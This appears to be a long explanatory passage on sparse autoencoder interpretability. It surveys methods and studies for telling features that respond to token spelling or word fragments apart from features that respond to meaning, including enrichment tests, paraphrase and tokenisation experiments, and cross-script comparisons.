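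Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to model design. Gemma uses one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses two. An early Llama feature can therefore respond clearly to a token without promoting any recognisable group of tokens. The version based on input tokens is better for finding fragment features in Llama's early layers.

### A feature for "ex" that counts as semantic

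Feature 16382 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B passes all three tests. Its top ten tokens are six forms of "ex" with different capitals and spacing, followed by " exh", " EXC", " eks" and "exc". Its edit similarity is 0.33 (above the 0.19 cutoff), its embedding similarity is 0.48 (above the 0.33 cutoff), and its entropy is 0.46 (below the 0.55 cutoff).

In the same layer, feature 0 promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", which share a meaning. The next table compares the edit similarity of these two features with that of two fragment features from Neuronpedia, calculated with the same formula from their promoted tokens.

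| Feature | Promoted tokens | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Gemma-2-9B | "freezer", "ice", "cold", "frozen" and others | 0.315 |
| 16382, Gemma-2-9B | Forms of "ex", "exh", "exc" | 0.330 |
| 8637, Gemma-2-2B | "ech", "eler", "ej", "epro" and others in "e" | 0.337 |
| 20251, GPT-2 small | "pport", "seless", "cci", "igi", "isine", "awei" | 0.118 |

Tokens that share only a first letter score slightly higher on edit similarity than words about cold. The feature whose fragments probably end in "u" scores lowest, because the pieces that complete "Support" and "Gucci" look nothing alike. This feature would fail the cutoffs for both Gemma models, although GPT-2 would need its own cutoff. Edit similarity can therefore be high for one fragment feature and low for another, depending on which tokens they promote.

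Embedding similarity doesn't reliably separate lexical from semantic features. It is higher for the "ex" feature (0.48) than for the feature about cold (0.42). Sato and Sasano found that embeddings contain information about letters as well as meaning, so tokens can have similar embeddings partly because they are spelled similarly.

In Liu and Deng's usage, calling feature 16382 "semantic" means that its top tokens form a coherent group. The "ex" tokens do, but the feature might promote the word for a former partner, the prefix in "ex-president", or the first piece of words such as "exhibition" and "exception". The token "eks" doesn't show which, since Danish and Indonesian use it both for "ex-" and at the start of longer words.

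Liu and Deng checked their classification against Llama-3-70B, which labeled whether a feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, the check left out features that passed only one or two of the three tests, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

Under the judge's instructions, tokens that merely share a few letters are not coherent, but the same word with different capitalization is. The top five tokens of feature 16382 are all forms of "ex". The judge would probably accept them, because "exh" and "exc" appear only further down the list.

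A second check tested whether the features affect the tokens they seem to promote. In eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers switched off up to 100 features that had passed, each on the prompt that activated it most. They compared each with a feature that had failed all three tests but fired on the same token and had an output direction of about the same length.

Switching off a passing feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off a comparison feature changed the same token's score by 0.02 to 0.13. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. This is good evidence that the promoted tokens describe a feature's effect on the output, but the effect doesn't have to involve meaning. A feature that promotes word pieces beginning with "ex" would do equally well on this test.

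Some fragment features may act mainly on attention and have little direct effect on the next token. To measure this, Liu and Deng multiply each feature's output direction by the matrices that the next layer's attention heads use to compare tokens. This gives every pair of features i and j a score in each head:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here, **q**_i is the query vector for a token with feature i, **k**_j is the key vector for a token with feature j, and d_head is the number of dimensions in each vector. In Gemma, semantic features tended to have lower attention scores than the rest. In Llama's early layers, features that recognised particular input tokens could have higher scores. This would make sense if early token features help attention join word pieces, but the researchers didn't separate word pieces from whole words.

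### Testing for a particular set of tokens

The similarity measures can show that a feature's tokens resemble each other, but not how. Token-set enrichment tests for one particular resemblance. It adapts a method biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in a sample.

The test starts with all V tokens in the vocabulary, ranked from the one a feature promotes most to the one it suppresses most. Researchers also choose a set S of tokens in advance, such as all tokens that begin with "e". A running sum then moves down the ranking, rising at each token in the set and falling at every other token. In the simplest version, the steps are sized so that the sum ends at zero, and the enrichment score is the furthest it gets from zero:

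$$ES = \max_r\left|\frac{h_r}{|S|}-\frac{r-h_r}{V-|S|}\right|$$

Here |S| is the number of tokens in the set, and h_r is the number of them among the top r. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, two of which begin with "e". If these two rank first and third, the sum is 0.5 after the first token, 0.375 after the second, and peaks at 0.875 after the third. If they rank fourth and eighth, the sum never gets further from zero than 0.375.

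In 2024, researchers tried the method on 5,000 features from a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They based some token sets on spelling, such as the 2,775 tokens written entirely in capitals, and others on grammar or meaning, such as verb forms and the 300 most common girls' names.

Testing a whole set of tokens can be better than reading the top of a list. For example, the enrichment test showed that feature 89 promotes tokens in capitals generally, whereas its most promoted tokens, pairs of capital letters after a space, suggest a much narrower rule about two-letter abbreviations.

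Feature 5382 scored highest for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The software that built the set had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which end in those letters but are not "-ing" forms of verbs. The feature did not promote these three, so it seems to follow the verb form and not just the letters.

Feature 18206 promotes girls' names. It fires on the token " Carol", and also on "ole" when the tokeniser splits "Carole" into "Car" and "ole", but not on "ole" by itself. Someone who saw "ole" in a list of active tokens could easily mistake this for a fragment feature. The promoted names show that the tokens share a subject, much as the Welsh and Irish tokens did for the Celtic feature in Gemma-3-27B.

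However, a high score doesn't prove that the set is the right description. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but it also promotes "Mr" and often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his", so "male names" is at best part of what it does. Sets can also overlap. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which share many tokens. Only tokens in just one of the sets could distinguish the two descriptions.

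The main limitation is that someone has to think of the set first. No list of ordinary spelling or vocabulary sets would have revealed Bricken and colleagues' feature for base64 strings that encode text. Testing thousands of sets makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also that a wrong one scores highly by chance. The 2024 analysis didn't calculate how high a score must be to rule this out.

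A program can generate many of the token sets needed to identify fragment features, including 52 based on a token's first or last letter and others based on common prefixes and suffixes. Sets defined by meaning take more work and are never complete. A search using these sets would therefore find spelling rules more reliably than shared subjects, and a feature that matches no subject set could still be semantic.

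The token ranking must also fit the rule being tested. Feature 8637 promotes tokens that begin with "e", so researchers can test that rule on a ranking of promoted tokens. That ranking wouldn't work for feature 20251, whose rule is "ends in u", because the feature promotes tokens such as "pport" and "cci". Researchers would instead rank tokens by how strongly they activate the feature, or by how well they match its encoder direction, and test the rule on that ranking.

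### A combination that could flag fragment features

Three measurements of a feature's active tokens would together cover most cases, though none is enough alone. Entropy separates features that activate on one token from those that activate on many. The share of activation on word pieces, which a program can identify from the tokeniser's output, separates features for word pieces from those for whole words. Enrichment tests can then show whether the tokens share a spelling or subject. All three should use activations of every strength.

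The table shows the results to expect for five kinds of feature. No one has published a test of this combination.

| Feature fires on | Entropy | Share on word pieces | Enriched spelling set | Enriched subject set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lat" in any word | 0 | High | Not needed | None |
| Many pieces that end in "u" | High | High | "Ends in u" | None |
| Many colour words | High | Low | None | Colours |
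| Many unrelated pieces | High | High | None | None |
| Pieces of Celtic words | High | High | None | Celtic languages |

High entropy across tokens, a high share of activation on word pieces and no shared subject would together indicate a fragment feature that covers many tokens. If a spelling pattern is overrepresented among those tokens, it would also provide a short description, such as "tokens ending in u". If neither a spelling pattern nor a subject is overrepresented, the feature may follow a rule that these measurements don't detect, or no rule at all.

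The tokens a feature promotes should be measured separately, because a feature such as 8637 may follow a rule only in its output. Comparing the model with a random one would also help show whether a group of fragments reflects something the model learned.

Prefixes such as "glyco-" would remain difficult because the spelling and the subject nearly always appear together. Both kinds of set could be enriched for the same feature, and more text of the same sort would not help.

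## Text interventions that separate lexical from semantic features

A researcher can write text that separates the letters "glyco" from the subject of sugar. The Russian word for glycogen, "гликоген", means the same thing but is written in Cyrillic. An invented username such as "glycopanda" contains the letters but has nothing to do with sugar. A feature that fires on the Russian word and not on the username probably responds to the chemistry.

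### Three changes to a text

Researchers can change a text's meaning while keeping its form, change its form while keeping its meaning, or change only how a word is split into tokens. The table shows the expected results for three invented features.

| Feature | Same form, different meaning | Same meaning, different form | Same word, different split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: the token "doctor" | Fires on "doctor the accounts" | Inactive on "physician" | Inactive if "doctor" becomes "doc" and "tor" |
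| Semantic: medical doctors | Inactive on "doctor the accounts" | Fires on "physician" | Fires once the model has joined the pieces |
| Fragment: the token "iens" | Fires in both "sapiens" and "Aliens" | Inactive on "humans" | Inactive if the new split has no "iens" |

Fragment features and whole-word features respond similarly to all three changes. Telling them apart requires text in which the same fragment appears inside several unrelated words.

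The simplest way to test whether a feature responds to a token's form is to give the model the token without context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of features in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 could activate on a single token. Some of these features may still be semantic, because a word has meaning on its own, and a feature for vegetables should fire on "vegetables". A minority of features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and their behaviour looked more semantic.

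### Why sparsity can favour a stable cue

The most thorough test of this kind concerns features that seem to detect reasoning. When a language model reasons step by step, its text differs from other text in both content and wording, with frequent use of words such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first show mathematically why a dictionary might capture the wording and lose the content.

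They write the model's activation vector on reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector **g** stands for everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, and b sets its strength.

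The dictionary in this model already contains all k directions, which are perpendicular to each other. The feature strengths minimise the squared error plus λ times the total strength. Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be solved for separately. The best strength is the true one minus λ/2, or zero if the true strength is below λ/2.

The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses only λ/2. The varied content is spread over k − 1 directions with a typical strength of b/√(k − 1) each, and most of these fall below λ/2 when k is large. The theorem states that the expected squared strength that survives is at most

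$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 75% of its strength for any k. The varied content keeps at most 48% of its squared strength when spread over 16 directions, and at most 1.4% when spread over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep only the K strongest features. If K stays fixed while k grows, the surviving share of the varied content shrinks towards zero.

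Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require a more specific feature to take over. But the proof assumes perpendicular directions, normally distributed random variation, and a dictionary that is already ideal. It covers only the step that chooses feature strengths, not the training that produces the dictionary. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments rather than a full account of sparse autoencoders.

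The theorem also favours whatever is stable over whatever varies, whether or not the stable part is spelling. **v**₁ could equally be a meaning that the model represents in the same way however it is worded. Only experiments can show whether the model has such a stable direction for the meaning, and therefore whether dictionaries favour form over meaning.

### Injecting a feature's favourite tokens

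The experiments covered 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. They used six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and two reasoning datasets, one with 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and worked reasoning, the other with 6,000 questions on many subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly general web text.

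In each configuration, the researchers looked for features that fired more strongly on reasoning text than on ordinary text. They compared 1,000 passages of each type, cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's strongest activation in each passage. Their main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations for the two types of text divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They kept up to 100 of the top qualifying features as candidates.

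For each candidate, they then listed the tokens and short sequences that activated it most on average. They inserted these into ordinary passages in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading three tokens through the text, replacing random words, or adding one three-token sequence. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the largest effect that any of the eight methods produced:

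- **Token-driven:** d of at least 0.8
- **Partially token-driven:** d from 0.5 to 0.8
- **Weakly token-driven:** d from 0.2 to 0.5
- **Context-dependent:** d below 0.2, or no statistically significant effect

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. In the other eight configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. The table shows one layer from each model, with candidates chosen using the mathematics problems.

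| Model and layer | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58% | 13% | 19% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

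The totals depend heavily on the weakest class. Excluding that class, 29% to 75% of candidates responded in the main configurations, but only 8% to 20% did in the two Gemma-2 models.

The researchers compared the text containing insertions with untouched text, but not with text containing random inserted tokens. Any insertion disrupts a passage, and some features may respond to the disruption. That is unlikely to explain the large effects, but it could account for some of the small ones. EleutherAI's earlier test for lexical features avoided part of this problem by placing a feature's tokens among random ones.

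Averages can also hide large differences between features. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, almost the 558.3 they reached on reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half the 144.2 on reasoning text. The insertions therefore reproduced the full response of some features, but not of a typical one.

### Searching for counterexamples

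A feature that doesn't respond to inserted tokens could still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in total, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for texts that would refute a link between each feature and reasoning.

Gemini read a feature's favourite tokens and strongest examples and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of text:

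- Ordinary passages that contained the proposed pattern. These counted as false positives if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on reasoning text.
- Paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples, with the same content in different words. These counted as false negatives if the feature stayed below 5% of its highest activation.

Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, and the search ended early once it had three of each. It then classified the feature using all the evidence. None of the 248 features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the other configurations met the criteria either.

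Feature 13118 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is a typical case. It fired on reasoning about calculations done in separate steps, and also on passages about wrapping plates separately, curling hair in sections and ironing shirt collars. It didn't fire on a paraphrase that explained how to count the minutes from half past ten to noon.

A search with up to 50 paraphrases will find a few failures for almost any feature, since even one that fires on 90% of paraphrases would miss five out of 50. But according to the paper's statistics for 153 features, three-quarters needed no more than two rounds of search, so most features failed on a large share of the texts.

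It is less clear that these texts separate form from meaning. The passage about the plates contains phrases such as "First, I'll", but it also describes a plan with several steps, so a feature for planning would fire on it because of its meaning. Some paraphrases also removed more than cue words. In one original, a person works out how to approach a problem about stickers. The paraphrase gives only the subtraction and its result, omitting the deliberation.

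### What the result covers

The study used a deliberately strict definition of a reasoning feature, which had to fire reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on ordinary text with the same phrases, and remain stable when the wording changed. Few features of any kind may pass this test, and the study didn't apply it to features for simpler concepts, such as animals or cities, for comparison.

The researchers' method of choosing candidates also favoured features that respond to wording, because the reasoning text and the ordinary text differed in style as well as content. They chose candidates this way intentionally, to check a method that other researchers use. A different method may select features that behave differently. In the backtracking experiment by Wang and colleagues, a feature trained on longer spans often detected the behaviour without its usual cue words.

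Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Their results don't rule out that information about reasoning is spread over many features, or that a single feature responds to both a cue and the reasoning itself.

A small steering experiment does little to show whether features respond to form or meaning. The researchers amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B and measured the model's accuracy on two benchmarks. On the GPQA science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper describes the changes as minimal or negative, but the largest is a drop of 24.3 percentage points. Strong amplification can disrupt a model whatever the feature represents, so these drops don't distinguish between the two.

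### When a paraphrase switches off a semantic feature

A feature that stops firing on a paraphrase may not be lexical. In dictionaries that keep only the K strongest features, it can also stop firing because other features have become slightly stronger.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance that a GPT-2 feature active on a text would also be active on a paraphrase. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, this chance fell from 64.5% with K at 32 to 49.7% with K at 128. Dictionary size changed it by only about two percentage points.

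Features can still disappear under paraphrase when K is larger. More of them can be active, but the cutoff moves to a range where many features have almost the same score. With K at 128 in the largest dictionary, 54% of inputs had a gap of less than 0.01 between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared from the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

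The researchers then changed the training so that active features would stay ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases. On new texts, this raised a feature's chance of staying active by 8.83 percentage points, so at least part of the loss of active features came from the ranking rather than from the text's meaning or wording.

In any test with paraphrases, it therefore helps to record a feature's score before the dictionary selects the strongest features. If the score barely changes but the feature drops out, the result is not evidence that the feature is lexical. Being outranked by other features doesn't explain the failures Ma and colleagues found in Gemma, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries use a separate threshold for each feature. A feature there can still drop out if its score falls just below its threshold.

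Most fragment features described on Neuronpedia fire on far fewer than 0.5% of tokens. Huang and colleagues excluded features that rare from their averages because the features had too few examples, so the size of the effect for fragment features is unknown.

### Placing a fragment inside a real word

Inserting "wait" into a passage is easy because the tokeniser will nearly always produce the same token, but a fragment is harder to insert. Typing "pat" directly before "tern" produces "pattern", which is probably a single token. Putting spaces around "rolling" produces the token with a leading space, which is different from the "rolling" token in "patrolling".

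There are two ways to make sure the input contains the intended fragment as a token. One is to search a large text for words in which the tokeniser produces the fragment, put these words into new sentences, and check the tokens again. The other is to bypass the tokeniser and give the model a chosen sequence of tokens.

The second method works because many token sequences produce the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of " cat", which could be one token, a space and "cat", or a sequence of single characters. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. A byte-pair encoding tokeniser always splits a given text the same way, so models rarely receive the other splits as input. The paper reports that models still perform well on a range of tasks when given unusual splits.

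*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) represents all splits of a string as paths through a graph, where each node is a position in the string and each connection is a token linking one position to a later one. It samples random paths and compares the model's outputs. Since every path spells the same text, any difference comes from the split alone. No one seems to have published such a test for dictionary features, but the same method would apply, comparing a feature's activations instead of the model's outputs.

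*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses a token's leading space to separate complete words from fragments. This excludes pieces from the middle or end of a word, but not the first piece of a split word, which can also have a leading space. In the middle of a sentence, the " pat" in "patrolling" can be the same token as the complete word " pat". To tell them apart, a program also has to check whether the next token continues the word.

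### A test for a feature on "pat"

Suppose a feature fires on "pat" in "patrolling", which Llama-2 splits into "pat" and "rolling". Four sentences can narrow down what it responds to:

1. "Two soldiers were patrolling the border", with the normal split.
2. "She gave the dog a pat."
3. "Two soldiers were guarding the border."
4. The first sentence again, but with "patrolling" forced into "p", "at" and "rolling".

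The second sentence keeps the token and changes the meaning, the third keeps most of the meaning and changes the form, and the fourth changes only how the text is split into tokens. The table shows the expected results for five possible rules and the token on which the feature should fire.

| The feature follows | "patrolling", normal split | "pat" as a word | "guarding" | "patrolling", forced split |
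|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "pat" | Yes, on "pat" | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens that begin with "p" | Yes, on "pat" | Yes | No | Yes, on "p" |
| A light touch | Possibly, on "pat" | Yes | No | No |
| The word "patrolling" | Yes, on "rolling" | No | No | Yes, on "rolling" |
| Guarding in general | Yes, on "rolling" | No | Yes | Yes, on "rolling" |

The model has seen both pieces of "patrolling" only when it reaches "rolling", so a feature that depends on the complete word can't fire before then. An experiment should therefore record activations on every piece of the word. The sentences with "patrolling" and "pat" also need different preceding text, because otherwise the activations at "pat" would be identical.

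A feature for a light touch might fire briefly on the "pat" in "patrolling", before the model reaches the rest of the word. To distinguish it from a feature for the token "pat", the researchers would need a fifth sentence, such as "She gave the dog a stroke", where only the touch feature should fire on "stroke".

The forced split can mislead if the model fails to rejoin the word. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama-2 recovers most artificially split words, but not all. If a feature for guarding stays inactive, the model may not have joined "p", "at" and "rolling" into "patrolling". A researcher could check this with Kaplan and colleagues' word-repetition task. The split test is also more informative in a layer where the joining is complete, since even a semantic feature might not activate before then.

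Other words would make useful controls. "Northeastern" is also split into several tokens in Llama-2, so a feature that fires on its first piece may respond to split words in general. If "patient" is a single token, it would test whether the feature responds to the letters "pat" without the token "pat". Other words that begin with the token "pat" would show whether the feature fires on it everywhere or only in "patrolling".

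Researchers should put each word into many sentences rather than one, and report how often and how strongly the feature fires. They should also avoid shortening the sentences, because Tian and colleagues found that many features fail to fire on shortened versions of their own examples.

### Words with several meanings

Words with more than one meaning make it possible to change the meaning while keeping the form. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as "space" does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, its meaning differs between the two, as it does for "space" when one of the sentences is about astronauts.

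The researchers identified the feature that fired most strongly on the word in each sentence. Ideally, this feature should change when, and only when, the word's meaning changes. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and found that meanings became easier to separate starting around layer 6. This is consistent with the view that early layers mainly represent the form of words.

The share of different meanings that activate different features is not a good measure on its own. A dictionary whose features fire at random would get an almost perfect score, because two meanings would almost never activate the same feature. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend measures that also account for whether the same meaning activates the same feature.

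The strongest feature can differ between two meanings of a word even if the features aren't both semantic. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the strongest feature most promotes the tokens "oons", "istics" and "oon". These complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", so the feature seems to represent "ball" as the beginning of a longer word. For "ball" in sport, the strongest feature promotes "handler" and "player". The test counts this pair as a success, although one of the two features probably depends on spelling rather than meaning.

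If the same feature is strongest for both meanings of a word, it could be lexical, but it could also respond to something else the sentences share. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may not reflect the word's meaning at all. Measuring a single feature's activation on every sentence and comparing the two meanings directly would be more informative about that feature.

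PS-Eval includes only words that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token, so it doesn't test fragments. A version for fragments could compare one fragment in two host words instead of one word with two meanings. "Sapiens" and "Aliens" would suit a feature on "iens".

### Translations and changes of script

A translation keeps the meaning and changes nearly all the tokens. Serbian allows a more precise comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other letter by letter, which changes the characters but not the words.

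*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each sentence, Karne recorded which features of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary were active in Gemma-3-27B at the last token. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one.

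| What changes | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including the meaning (English and Russian) | 0.13 |

If each sentence has 15 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means that the English and Russian versions share about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The two versions share hardly any tokens, so spelling can't explain the difference. At least some features in this dictionary therefore respond to meaning, so sparsity doesn't always favour features that respond to wording.

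However, the last token of a sentence is usually a full stop. By that point, the model has combined information from the whole sentence, and features for individual word pieces may no longer be active. The high overlap covers only the features active at the end of a sentence, so it doesn't show how many features respond to fragments earlier in the sentence.

Karne then tested individual features that had fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject. In layer 53, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer than the comparison with English, because Karne had selected the features for firing on English and Russian. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, fired on every version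 of a sentence about a skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

The two versions have the same meaning, so even features with a semantic label depend partly on form. Karne suggests that these features work best on the kinds of text most common in training data, where Serbian Cyrillic is rare. A more general feature might also fire in place of the missing one. A feature that doesn't fire on a translation may therefore still be semantic, while one that does is unlikely to be purely lexical.

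Other studies found larger effects of script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) identified features of Gemma-2-2B associated with particular languages. The features for languages such as Hindi or Russian written in Latin letters overlapped little with those for the native script, and hardly at all with those for English. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026), activations for the native and romanised versions of a sentence became less similar in later layers.

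These results are compatible with the high overlap for Serbian. Features for a language are more likely than features for a subject to depend on script, and romanised Hindi or Russian is less common in ordinary text than Serbian in either script. The overlap between the Serbian scripts also dropped sharply near the end of the model.

The two Serbian scripts could also help test what fragment features respond to. Serbian writes the sound "u" as "u" in Latin script and "у" in Cyrillic, which are encoded as different characters. If feature 36 in Gemma-2-2B fires on tokens that end in either one, it responds to the letter's sound or role in the word. If it fires only on the Latin tokens, it may respond to the written character, or the model may not represent Cyrillic endings well enough for the feature to detect them.
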